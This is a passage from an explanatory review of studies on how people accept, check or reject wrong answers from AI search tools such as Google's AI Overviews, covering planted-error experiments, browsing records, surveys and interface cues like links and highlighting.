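The last two rows are the most relevant to AI Overviews, which also appear without the user asking for them. "I don't know" answers almost disappeared in these rows too, so the effect did not depend on people choosing to consult the AI.

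When advice appeared unasked and there was no pay, wrong answers rose from about 38 percent of the total to about 92 percent. About 34 points of that increase match the fall in "I don't know" answers, and 20 points match the fall in correct answers. So most of the extra wrong answers came from people who would otherwise have recognized that they didn't know, which a comparison of correct answers alone would have missed.

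People may have typed in the advice without believing it, because it gave them something to put in an empty box and film trivia hardly matters. This less worrying explanation probably accounts for some of the effect, but it doesn't fit well with the experiment in which Marcoccia and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer. Average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI or pay, and 75.9 with AI.

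Marcoccia and colleagues made the AI wrong nearly all the time so that following it would not be sensible. The experiments therefore don't show what happens with a tool that is usually right. People using such a tool might say "I don't know" just as rarely, but most of the answers they gave instead would be correct. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered these film questions correctly, although all those tested failed on the hardest one.

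### Confidence in the wrong answer

In the other experiments, too, people given wrong AI answers felt no less sure of themselves. In the health experiment, average confidence was 5.33 out of 7 with plain links and 5.27 with the misleading AI Overview. The car buyers rated the AI tool and the search engine equally reliable, though the AI tool had just given more than half of them wrong information. In the video study, average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 whether people had a helpful assistant, a deceiving one or none.

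Shaw and Nave had participants solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that was secretly wrong about half the time. Average confidence was higher with the chatbot (77.0 percent) than without it (65.3 percent). Confidence did not clearly fall among people who happened to get more of the wrong answers.

The rise in confidence seems to depend on what people would have used instead of AI. Participants in the health, car and video experiments had another source of information, and the AI did not change how confident they were. In the experiments with puzzles and film trivia, participants otherwise had only their own reasoning or memory, and AI advice made them considerably more confident. Someone choosing between an AI Overview and a page of links is like the participants who had another source, while someone who would otherwise not have searched is like those who had only their own reasoning or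 memory.

In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and a rating 10 points higher was associated with 22 percent higher odds of being right. But people were about equally confident on puzzles the chatbot got right and puzzles it got wrong, so their confidence gave them no particular reason to check its mistakes.

### Whether payment and feedback help

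If people accept wrong answers because they don't make the effort to think, paying them for accuracy should help. It helped somewhat in the film experiments. When AI advice appeared automatically, payment doubled the share of correct answers from 7 to 14 percent, but people without AI got 27 percent right. Where advice was optional, paid participants asked for it less often, on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in one experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in another.

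Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that pay would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign that it did. Pay raised the share of "I don't know" answers by a few percentage points with or without AI, though the increase was not always large enough to rule out chance. Under the payment rule, people shown AI advice they hadn't asked for would have lost an average of 6 or 7 cents a question, compared with about 1 cent for people with no AI.

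Shaw and Nave combined a larger reward with immediate feedback in an experiment with 450 people. Participants in one group earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2 percent of the time, compared with 87.6), so they were not simply becoming suspicious of everything the chatbot told them.

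With pay and feedback, accuracy rose from 30.7 to 45.5 percent on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, and from 42.4 to 64.2 percent on puzzles without the chatbot. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points among participants motivated by pay and feedback, and by about 12 points among the others. The motivated participants resisted wrong advice better, but their accuracy fell further because they had more correct answers to lose. These comparisons are rough, since each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

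It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the pay, because Shaw and Nave always gave pay and feedback together. The feedback may have mattered more, since people learned from it directly that the chatbot made mistakes. Searchers rarely get such feedback, so someone who reads the wrong opening year for a museum, for example, will probably never find out.

Time pressure had little effect on whether people followed wrong answers. In an experiment with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some of them 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 72.3 percent of the time with the limit and 74.6 percent without it. People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. About a third of the participants consulted the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people do without one.

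The three main experiments and a small online sample had 1,372 participants in total. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer in 73.2 percent of cases. They rejected it and found the right answer in 19.7 percent, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in the remaining 7.1 percent.

### When AI answers lower overall accuracy

These experiments were mostly about the harm from wrong answers, but readers also gain from correct ones. A simple calculation weighs the two. Suppose a correct AI answer raises the share of people who get a question right by *b* percentage points, compared with what they would have managed otherwise, and a wrong one lowers it by *h* points. If a fraction *e* of the AI's answers are wrong, the average change in accuracy is:

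(1 − *e*) × *b* − *e* × *h*

This equals zero when *e* = *b* / (*b* + *h*). If the AI is wrong more often than that, people would be more accurate overall without it.

For the car buyers, a correct answer was worth 3 points (95.3 minus 92.3) and the wrong one cost 46 (93 minus 47). The break-even error rate is 3 / 49, or about 6 percent. For the puzzles, Shaw and Nave report a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15, which gives about 62 percent. (The unrounded figures from their first experiment give 64.)

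| Task | What people had without AI | Gain from a correct answer | Loss from a wrong answer | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing cars | A search engine | 3 | 46 | 6% |
| Puzzles, first experiment | Their own reasoning | 25 | 15 | 62% |
| Puzzles, no pay or feedback | Their own reasoning | 26 | 12 | 69% |
| Puzzles, pay and feedback | Their own reasoning | 17 | 19 | 47% |

AI search seems to do more harm than good when its error rate exceeds 6 percent in the experiment with car comparisons, and 62 percent in the one with puzzles. These break-even rates don't really conflict, because most of the difference comes from how well people did without AI. If everyone simply copied the AI, their error rate would equal the AI's, so they would benefit whenever it made fewer mistakes than they did. People with a search engine got about 7 percent of the car comparisons wrong, and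 people working alone got about 54 percent of the puzzles wrong. Both figures are close to the break-even rates.

The video study fits the same pattern. People who had not watched the relevant passage got about half the questions right without an assistant. A helpful assistant raised that by 27 points for short videos and a deceiving one lowered it by 29. The break-even rate is therefore about 48 percent. This comparison is looser than the others because people chose whether to watch.

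The puzzle rate of 62 percent is somewhat higher than 54 percent because people did not copy blindly. When they consulted the chatbot in that experiment, they followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. Even this limited ability to tell good advice from bad makes an unreliable tool more useful.

For AI search, the car experiment has the better comparison, because most people who see an AI Overview have a search engine in front of them. But its break-even rate of 6 percent is uncertain. The gain of 3 points could be chance, and if the true gain were zero, any errors would make the tool harmful. The gain could not have been larger than about 8 points, since people with the search engine already got 92.3 percent right. A gain of 8 points would put the break-even rate at 14 percent. The loss is uncertain too. Only 27 of the 51 AI users received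 a wrong answer, and all 27 chose wrongly, so the loss per wrong answer seen was closer to 93 points than 46, which would lower the break-even rate to about 3 percent.

In Oumi's test, 9 percent of AI Overviews were wrong, which is above the break-even rate for comparing cars and far below the one for puzzles. Those rates may not apply to Oumi's trivia questions, because nobody has measured how much a correct answer helps or a wrong one hurts on such questions. The health experiment comes closest to a real AI Overview, but it had no group that saw a correct one. Since 65.9 percent of people were right with plain links, a correct AI Overview could have added at most 34 percentage points. The wrong one took away 23 points, so the break-even rate for those questions could be anything up to 60 percent.

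The calculation also assumes that the AI's errors are spread evenly over the questions people ask. If it mostly fails where ordinary results are bad too, a wrong answer does less harm, because people would often have been wrong anyway. Spatharioti and colleagues chose the opposite case, where the model failed and the search engine worked well. The gain and loss could also change with the error rate, since people might stop relying on a tool they had often caught making mistakes. Finally, the calculation leaves out the minutes saved on each car comparison, treats "I don't know" as no better than a false belief, and counts a mistake about a turtle as equal to a mistake about a medicine.

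### Planted errors, paid participants and immediate tests

An experiment with a planted error can show how often people accept a wrong answer they are shown, but not how often they accept one in daily life, which also depends on how often real answers are wrong. Researchers also choose the errors, which affects how persuasive they are. Shaw and Nave had the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer that many people reach on their own. Møller and colleagues told their assistant to be plausible. The model's own mistake about the Toyota was subtle because it gave a real measurement for the wrong seat position. A more obvious error, such as advice to put glue on pizza, would have fooled fewer people. Real errors include both subtle and obvious ones, in unknown proportions.

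Most participants had signed up for paid online studies, which could bias the results in either direction. A flat fee gives them a reason to finish quickly by taking the first answer on the screen. They may also assume that a tool provided by researchers must be good enough for the task, or that they are supposed to use it. Møller and colleagues suspect that such participants are more comfortable with technology than most people and so readier to rely on AI. But people who know that someone will mark their answers may take more care than they do at home.

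Above all, the participants had no personal stake in the answers. Nobody needed the car, and someone with a bad back might read about traction for an hour instead of a few minutes. The payments of 10 or 20 cents in these experiments are a poor substitute for the stakes of a real health decision. Outside an experiment, people can also ask a friend, a doctor or another chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked elsewhere, so they can't say how those who rejected the AI's advice arrived at their own answers.

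All five research teams tested people within minutes of the AI answer. They measured whether people gave a wrong answer, not whether they went on believing it. Lasting belief is hard to study with planted errors because researchers have a duty to tell participants about the deception afterward, as Møller and colleagues did, and this interferes with the belief they would want to measure. Someone who answered that traction helps with back pain may have forgotten it by evening or may have gone on to book an appointment, and the data would be the same in either case.

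## Browsing records and surveys: whether people open the sources

The best-known figure on whether people open sources outside experiments comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. In its browsing records, people opened a cited source about 1 percent of the times they saw an AI Overview.

### Pew's browsing panel

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on 900 American adults who let an app record the pages they visited in March 2025. They visited Google results pages 91,121 times and typed 68,879 distinct queries. Recruiters found the participants by sampling home addresses (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026), so the panel should resemble the public more closely than the volunteers in most online experiments do.

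The app recorded which pages people visited but not what Google showed them, so Pew reran every query in April and saved the first page of results, with the text of any AI Overview and up to three of its sources. The researchers then classified each visit to a results page by what the person did next.

| Next action | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | – |
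| Opened an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to another site | about 65% | about 69% |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.)

Pew counted a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds or more. A person who switched to another app to check the answer would look the same in the data as one who believed it and put the phone away.

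The two columns also cover different kinds of searches, which could explain part of the gap between 8 and 15 percent. Someone who types the name of a bank wants its website and will click, and Google has little reason to write an AI Overview for that search. A person asking how long to boil an egg might not have clicked on anything even without an AI Overview.

Chapekis and colleagues tried to account for differences between searches with a regression, a statistical model that compares searches with similar characteristics. The model included the number of words in the query, whether it began with a question word, and whether it had both a noun and a verb. It also gave each person a separate baseline so that a few people who rarely click anything would not distort the comparison. For short keyword searches, the model estimated that an AI Overview was still associated with roughly half the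 odds of a click and 60 percent higher odds of ending the session. For full questions, the odds of a click were about a quarter to a third lower and the odds of ending the session about 30 percent higher. These smaller differences are more relevant here because people who type a full question are often looking for a fact that an AI Overview could get wrong.

The statistical model still does not account for what people wanted, since a search for a shop's name and a request for a definition can have the same length and grammar. Chapekis and colleagues say they cannot make causal claims. Google complained of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication.

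The study's main flaw is that Pew collected the results pages weeks after people had searched. Some pages that had an AI Overview in April must have had none in March, and vice versa. Random mix-ups of this kind make two groups look more alike than they are, so the true gap in clicks could be wider than the gap Pew found.

The 1 percent figure is less reliable. Pew counted a click on a cited source only if the next page matched one of the links it saved in April. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran the same searches on two days, and their results imply that only about 28 percent of the pages cited on one day were also cited on the other. If links changed as much between March and April 2025, Pew missed most of the clicks on cited sources, and the true rate was nearer 4 percent than 1. That is a rough upper guess, because citations for trending searches probably change faster than most, and because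 Pew credited the AI Overview with any click on a link that also appeared in the ordinary results.

### A field experiment that hid AI Overviews

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) tested how AI Overviews affect clicks by removing them for some people at random. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific in January 2026 and recorded their desktop browsing for two weeks. For one group of 374 people, a browser extension deleted every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. Afterward, over 95 percent of people in both groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

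| Searches | AI Overview visible | AI Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Share of searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, AI Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, AI Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The first two rows come from the June 2026 revision, as described by PPC Land, and the other two from the April draft. The overall figures in the April draft were 0.38 and 0.61. In the revision, AI Overviews cut clicks by 39.8 percent. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches where Google produced no AI Overview for the extension to hide, so it is unlikely that the groups just had different habits.

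The drop in clicks came entirely from AI Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80 percent of them. When one was hidden there, the first ordinary result gained the most clicks. However, Google chooses the position, so searches where the AI Overview appears further down may be ones where people wanted a website anyway. The drop was clear only for informational searches, which made up 71 percent of the total. For searches aimed at a particular website or a purchase, the estimates were too noisy to show an effect.

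The June revision found no evidence for Google's argument that AI Overviews mostly eliminate visits of little value. People stayed about as long on pages they opened with AI Overviews hidden as on pages they opened with AI Overviews visible, and they were no quicker to leave or press the back button. The effect on clicks also lasted beyond the first two weeks. Sen told the podcast host Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that about 60 percent of participants kept the extension after they were paid. When the researchers then swapped the two groups, clicks again rose for the group with AI Overviews hidden.

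The relative drop was similar in the experiment (about 40 percent) and Pew's panel (a little under half), but people clicked more often in the experiment. There, 27 percent of searches with an AI Overview led to at least one outside page, three times Pew's 9 percent. The extension recorded clicks as they happened, while Pew had to match page visits to links it collected later, so some real clicks must have ended up in the last row of Pew's table. The experiment also left out people who rarely used Google and covered only desktop computers. Pew's percentages are therefore more reliable for comparison than for measuring how often people open pages.

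The two studies' figures for clicks on cited sources are closer than they seem. In an article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen wrote that links inside AI Overviews received about 8 percent of all clicks, and Sen told Seufert that this was higher than Pew's figure. But Pew's 1 percent is a share of visits, and it would be about one in nine as a share of clicks on pages with an AI Overview. If the 8 percent also refers to such pages, the experiment's participants opened a cited source about 3 times per 100 AI Overviews.

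Satisfaction did not change, with people in both groups rating Google around 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding things. Agarwal told Seufert that people asked after two weeks may have forgotten small gains in convenience. The ratings also can't show whether anyone was misled, because people who have accepted a wrong answer have no reason to rate Google lower.

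A third group of 295 people had every search redirected to AI Mode. They made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.53 across all the control group's searches, and rated Google about a point lower. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because so many people dropped out, some by uninstalling the extension and others by installing a different one to get around it. Those who stayed presumably disliked AI Mode less. They also had not chosen to use it, so they may behave differently from people who open it on their own.

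There is little comparable evidence for chatbots. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 undergraduates use nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The students had to judge whether each answer was accurate, but they moved the cursor over references or clicked them less than 25 percent of the time with every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, about 12 percent. This evidence is weak because 12 students from one university can't represent chatbot users, the questions were not their own, and some students may have already known the answers to questions such as why leaves change color in the fall.

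### What a missing click means

Most searches that show an AI Overview and end without a click would have ended that way anyway, so the missing clicks can't all be read as a drop in checking. In the field experiment, 73 of every 100 searches with an AI Overview led to no outside page, and 54 would have led to none with the AI Overview hidden. The AI Overview accounts for the other 19.

Even those 19 are mostly not missed checks of an AI answer, because people whose AI Overview is hidden have no AI answer to verify and open a page to find the answer. The experiment measured how often an AI Overview replaces reading a web page, not how often people who read an AI answer check it. Reading fewer pages can still affect what people believe, because a page may include a warning or a date that the summary left out.

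Browsing records set an upper limit on how often people check an AI answer by opening a page from the results. If people opened an outside page after 27 percent of AI Overviews, they checked at most 27 percent this way. The real share must be lower, because some of those visits were to shop, to read further or to reach a site the person already had in mind. People who open a page can also still miss an error, as some participants did in the health experiment by Bink and colleagues.

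Someone who does not click may simply have accepted the answer, and the field experiment offers weak evidence of this. Before it began, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information. When AI Overviews were visible, those who gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 made about 0.10 fewer clicks per search than the others. When AI Overviews were hidden, they made only about 0.02 fewer. This pattern would fit with trusting people relying on the AI answer instead of opening the sources, although the change from 0.10 to 0.02 could be due to chance.

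The more charitable reading is that people don't open the sources because the AI Overview has answered their question. Someone who wants to know when a match starts has no reason to open three pages once they have the time. Most of the AI Overviews in Oumi's test were right, so checking every one would waste a great deal of effort. But people who accept an error also stop at the AI Overview, and neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen reported whether the answers were right. Their records therefore can't show whether people click more often when the answer is wrong, which would be the best sign in a browsing record that people notice errors.

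People may also check answers in other ways, such as by searching again. Pew's data give little support for this, since people searched again or went elsewhere slightly less often after pages with an AI Overview than after pages without one. However, that figure combines second searches with visits to unrelated sites, and the searches with and without AI Overviews differed to begin with.

The field experiment is a better test of whether people search again to check AI Overviews, but its results are consistent with this being either fairly common or almost nonexistent. If AI Overviews led people to search again, that would raise the total number of searches in the control group, which still saw them. People in that group made about 98 searches each over two weeks, and those with AI Overviews hidden made about 5 fewer, with a margin of error of about 17 either way. A typical person in the control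 group saw an AI Overview on about 40 searches. Checking one in ten of those with another search would have added only 4 searches, far too few to detect. People without AI Overviews may also have searched more because they had not found what they needed, which would hide any extra checking in the control group.

A missing click is weak evidence that someone believed an AI Overview, because people can check it without clicking. They can compare it with the headlines below it, as the man who searched for news of Hulk Hogan's death did, or ask someone nearby. They can also dismiss the overview at once or scroll past without reading it.

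### What people say about trust and checking

Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* surveyed 5,153 American adults in August 2025. Of those who had seen AI summaries, 53 percent had at least some trust in them, including only 6 percent who trusted them a lot, and 46 percent had little or no trust. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries that summer and found that 50 percent of those who had recently seen AI search answers trusted them.

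The Reuters Institute also asked those people how often they clicked through to links. A third said always or often, 37 percent said sometimes, and 28 percent said rarely or never. Commercial surveys give both higher and lower figures. *How Are Google Users Changing Their Search Behavior With AI?* (McCormick, 2025) describes an American survey for the marketing agency NP Digital, in which 13 percent said they always clicked a link after reading an AI Overview and 31 percent said they often did. *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025) reports a survey by the website Exploding Topics, in which about 19 percent said they always or usually clicked through.

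| Survey | Respondents | Trust AI search answers | Always, often or usually click the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP Digital, May 2025 | 1,000 in the US | – | 44% |
| Reuters Institute, June–July 2025 | About 12,000 in six countries | 50% | 33% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | 5,153 in the US | 53% (at least some) | – |
| Martin, 2025 | 1,027 in the US | 8.5% always, 21% never | 19% |

Surveys that asked similar questions about trust got similar results. In two large surveys, about half of the people who see AI search answers expressed some trust in them, and Pew's suggests that few trust them strongly. The click figures vary more than twofold. Some of that variation must come from the wording of the questions and from who agreed to answer, since actual habits are unlikely to have changed so much within months.

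Surveys about checking in general give different results. National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, a commercial press release, reports that 17.4 percent of AI users always verify what AI tells them and about 12 percent rarely or never do. It also reports that 72 percent use Google to check an AI answer, while 46 percent look at the sources the AI cites. The press release is a weak source for exact figures, but it fits the idea that people often check by searching again. If they search on Google, the first thing they see may be another AI answer.

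### The claim that 8 percent check AI answers

Articles about AI search often repeat that only 8 percent of people check its answers. The claim probably comes from Martin's Exploding Topics article, whose subtitle says that only 8 percent "always check sources". In the survey, 7.71 percent said they always follow the links in AI Overviews, another 11 percent said they usually do, and a little over 40 percent said they rarely or never do, which leaves a large group in between. Exploding Topics belongs to Semrush, which sells tools for getting websites mentioned in AI search. The survey asked only about links, so it would have missed anyone who checks by searching again.

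Pew's browsing study also has an 8 percent figure, the share of visits with an AI Overview in which the user clicked an ordinary search result. That figure counts visits rather than people, and it doesn't measure checking. Neither source supports the claim that 8 percent of people check AI answers.

A newer figure can be misread in the same way. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026), a podcast about its annual survey, the researcher Amy Ross Arguedas said that around 4 percent of respondents in 27 countries always or often click from AI chatbots to news sources, compared with 19 percent for search engines. But most respondents don't use chatbots for news at all, so they couldn't have clicked. Only about 10 percent do so in a given week. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, quotes the survey's figure for chatbot users as 42 percent, and 42 percent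 of 10 percent is about 4 percent. The Decoder reported the 4 percent under a heading that almost nobody clicks through to the original sources.

### Why the surveys and the records disagree

The Reuters Institute's survey suggests that people open sources far more often than Pew's browsing records show, although the institute calls the two "broadly in line". Suppose that people who say they always or often click do so half the time, those who say sometimes do so one time in ten, and the rest never do. Respondents would then open a link after about 20 percent of AI answers. Pew found that people opened cited sources after 1 percent, and even the corrected guess of 4 percent is far lower than 20 percent.

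The field experiment suggests that much of the gap comes from a misunderstanding about which links count. Its participants opened some outside page after 27 percent of AI Overviews, usually from the ordinary results. Someone who read an AI Overview and then opened the first result below it could truthfully say in a survey that they click through, but Pew would not count this as opening a cited source. Many people may also not know which part of the page is the AI answer. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 19 percent did not know whether they had seen one in the past week, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Only 4% Of Searchers Don't Click From Google AI Overviews* raised the question of whether the respondents to NP Digital's survey knew what an AI Overview was.

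Surveys also measure shares of people, while browsing records measure shares of searches. Someone who makes 20 searches a day counts the same in a survey as someone who makes one, but contributes 20 times as much to the records. If heavy searchers click less often, the share of searches with a click will be lower than the average person's click rate.

The survey figures are probably too high. Ross Arguedas said on the podcast that people may not remember what they did or may give the answer that sounds better. A search that led to an hour of reading is easier to remember than the dozens that ended after one glance. People may also be thinking only of the answers they care about. In comments to the Reuters Institute, many said they treat an AI answer as a first pass and confirm it elsewhere, especially on health or politics. Someone who checks every answer about medicine, but asks about medicine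 in only one of every 30 searches, could truthfully say they check when it matters, even though their browsing record would show very few checks.

Browsing records can also make people look less careful than they are. Pew's categories cover only the next step after each search, so they would not include a source that someone came back to open ten minutes later, after reading an AI Overview and going to another site.

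Surveys and browsing records also give opposite results on who clicks. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 46 percent of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20 percent of those who distrusted them. The institute suggests that people may use the links to read more rather than to check, or may come to trust AI answers after seeing that the sources match. In the field experiment, people who trusted AI information clicked less. Both results could be right, because the survey asked about links in the AI answer and the experiment counted clicks to all outside websites. But some of the survey pattern may come from people who choose the strongest option on every question. Only about 80 people in the Martin survey said they always follow the links, but 63 percent of them also said they always trust AI Overviews, compared with 8.5 percent of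 all respondents.

### Whether field studies have measured beliefs

Neither Pew's browsing study nor the field experiment tested what people believed after a search, and no other published field study of AI search appears to have done so. The closest measure is of people's attitude toward AI. Agarwal and Sen asked participants at the end how much they trusted AI-generated information and found no clear difference between those who had seen AI Overviews for two weeks and those who had not.

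Researchers could use the same extension to run a better test. They could hide AI Overviews from a random half of participants, wait a few days, and then ask both halves about facts they had looked up. The control group in the field experiment saw AI Overviews on roughly 15,000 searches in two weeks, but nobody asked its members afterward what they believed. If 5 percent of those overviews contained an error on the point that mattered, the group saw about 750 wrong answers.

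## What makes people check: links, warnings and signs of uncertainty

The links in AI search answers could prompt people to check the answers, as could the notice in many chatbots that AI can make mistakes. Researchers have tested these cues and several others, such as coloring doubtful figures or having the chatbot say it is unsure. They have also tested paying people for accuracy and giving them a chatbot coach.

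A cue can change how much people trust AI without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose readers accept 90 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones. A warning that lowers both figures by 20 points makes readers less trusting, while one that lowers only the second figure makes them more discerning. Researchers can distinguish these effects only if they record how people respond to right answers as well as wrong ones.

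It also helps to know whether people doubted or checked an answer before they accepted or rejected it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies for lessons about AI systems that organizations offer to the public, such as an airline's customer service chatbot. They classified all 18 as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong). Studies of chatbots that real organizations run are rare, so most of the evidence comes from tools that researchers set up themselves.

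### Links to sources

Links make an AI answer seem more credible, even when they are broken or invented. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, a sample representative of American adults, text from real AI Overviews on nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. People who saw the text with links trusted it more, and were more willing to share it with a friend, than people who saw it without links. Broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones did. The increase was clear for only three of the nine topics: inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and whether AI will replace jobs.

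Participants in that experiment only rated the text, so it can't show whether links help people notice errors. Kim and colleagues tested this by asking participants eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented AI system called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was wrong half the time. The suggestion came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links.

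| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted it when right | Accepted it when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average for right and wrong answers. People often accepted the wrong ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

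Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When links came without an explanation, people accepted 6 percentage points more of the right answers and 10 points fewer of the wrong ones. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so readers could use them to catch errors. But the links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong, raising average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. This fits with Li and Aral's findings. Links of any quality seem to make people more confident, and good links can also help them answer correctly.

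Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 clicked a link on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right only 37.0 percent of the time, though this was higher than the 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't click. As in the health and video experiments, some of this difference may reflect who chose to click.

People may use links without opening them. In an earlier experiment with 404 people, Kim, Liao and Vorvoreanu (2024) asked participants what they had based each answer on. Those with an AI system said they had read its linked sources for 64 to 72 percent of questions, but they had clicked a link for only 31 to 35 percent. Some of that gap must come from faulty or flattering self-reports. But one participant explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

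Others check by searching. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six questions with a chatbot that gave working links, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Only 1 percent of the ordinary web pages that participants opened came from the chatbot's links, which supports the idea that counts of clicks on cited sources understate how often people check. But the researchers had put a "Web Search" button beside the chatbot that opened a Google search for the question, so searching took less effort than usual.

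The design of the links may matter too. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to signal how accurate a chatbot's answers are, cites research in which people engaged more with evidence when it was built into the page, for example behind a dropdown button.

### Explanations and contradictions

An explanation gives readers more chances to spot a mistake, but it also makes an answer look complete. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers and less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65.3 percent of the time without an explanation and 27.6 percent of the time with one.

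Some explanations contradicted the answers they accompanied. One of Theta's answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People still accepted wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted them, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. The contradictions evidently helped people reject wrong answers, but the comparison is rough because only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

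An explanation can also come from a second AI system that checks the first. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared such explanations with two other kinds of help. They asked 162 participants to judge 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of these facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an AI explanation of why the extracted fact was correct or not.

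| What people had for checking | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% |

(The last two columns are approximate. They follow from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate, given that 30 percent of the answers were wrong.)

People with the AI explanation worked fastest but missed most of the errors. They also rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group with the full article. People with three paragraphs told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people with the whole article, but they were stricter, so they caught a few more errors and rejected more right answers.

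The test put AI explanations at a disadvantage, because Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer. A model told to look for errors would probably have done better. Still, the result suggests that asking another chatbot to explain an AI search answer may be a poor way to check it, since the explanation may just be a good argument for the original answer.

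### Highlighting doubtful figures

The strongest evidence that a cue can prompt checking comes from the second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, which used the same kind of car comparisons as their first. All 120 participants used an AI tool based on GPT-3, an early language model. For some of them, the tool colored measurements by the probability the model had assigned to each number. Numbers with a probability of 50 percent or less appeared in red, and one group also saw more likely numbers in green.

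On the last comparison, where the model tended to make a mistake, 26 percent of people without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53 percent with red highlighting alone and 58 percent with red and green. The main reason was that highlighting led more people to ask again when the answer was likely to be wrong. Among participants who had first asked the tool to compare both cars in a single query, Spatharioti and colleagues found that only two of 19 without highlighting asked a useful follow-up question on either of the last two comparisons. With highlighting, five of 24 did so when the answer was largely reliable, and 15 of 31 did so when it was likely to be wrong.

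The experiment's conditions strongly favored highlighting, though. The researchers gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first query on the last comparison, so red appeared mostly where there was a mistake, and asking again usually fixed it. In ordinary use, a model may assign high confidence to a false figure or give the same wrong answer twice.

Li and Aral also tested highlighting. Some participants saw doubtful passages in orange, and others saw doubtful passages in orange and confident ones in green. Both versions reduced trust and willingness to share, and orange alone reduced them more. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence it shows is high or low. But no participants saw only green, so the experiment doesn't show that marking high confidence lowers trust by itself. The green may even have softened the effect of the orange.

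The results on trust and accuracy are compatible, because people can trust a tool a little less and catch more of its errors. The car buyers also rated the tool slightly less reliable with highlighting, giving it an average of 4.0 out of 5 with both colors and 3.8 with red alone, compared with 4.1 without highlighting, although these differences could be due to chance. Li and Aral did not measure whether people spotted errors, so the drop in trust they found could reflect better judgment or just general unease.

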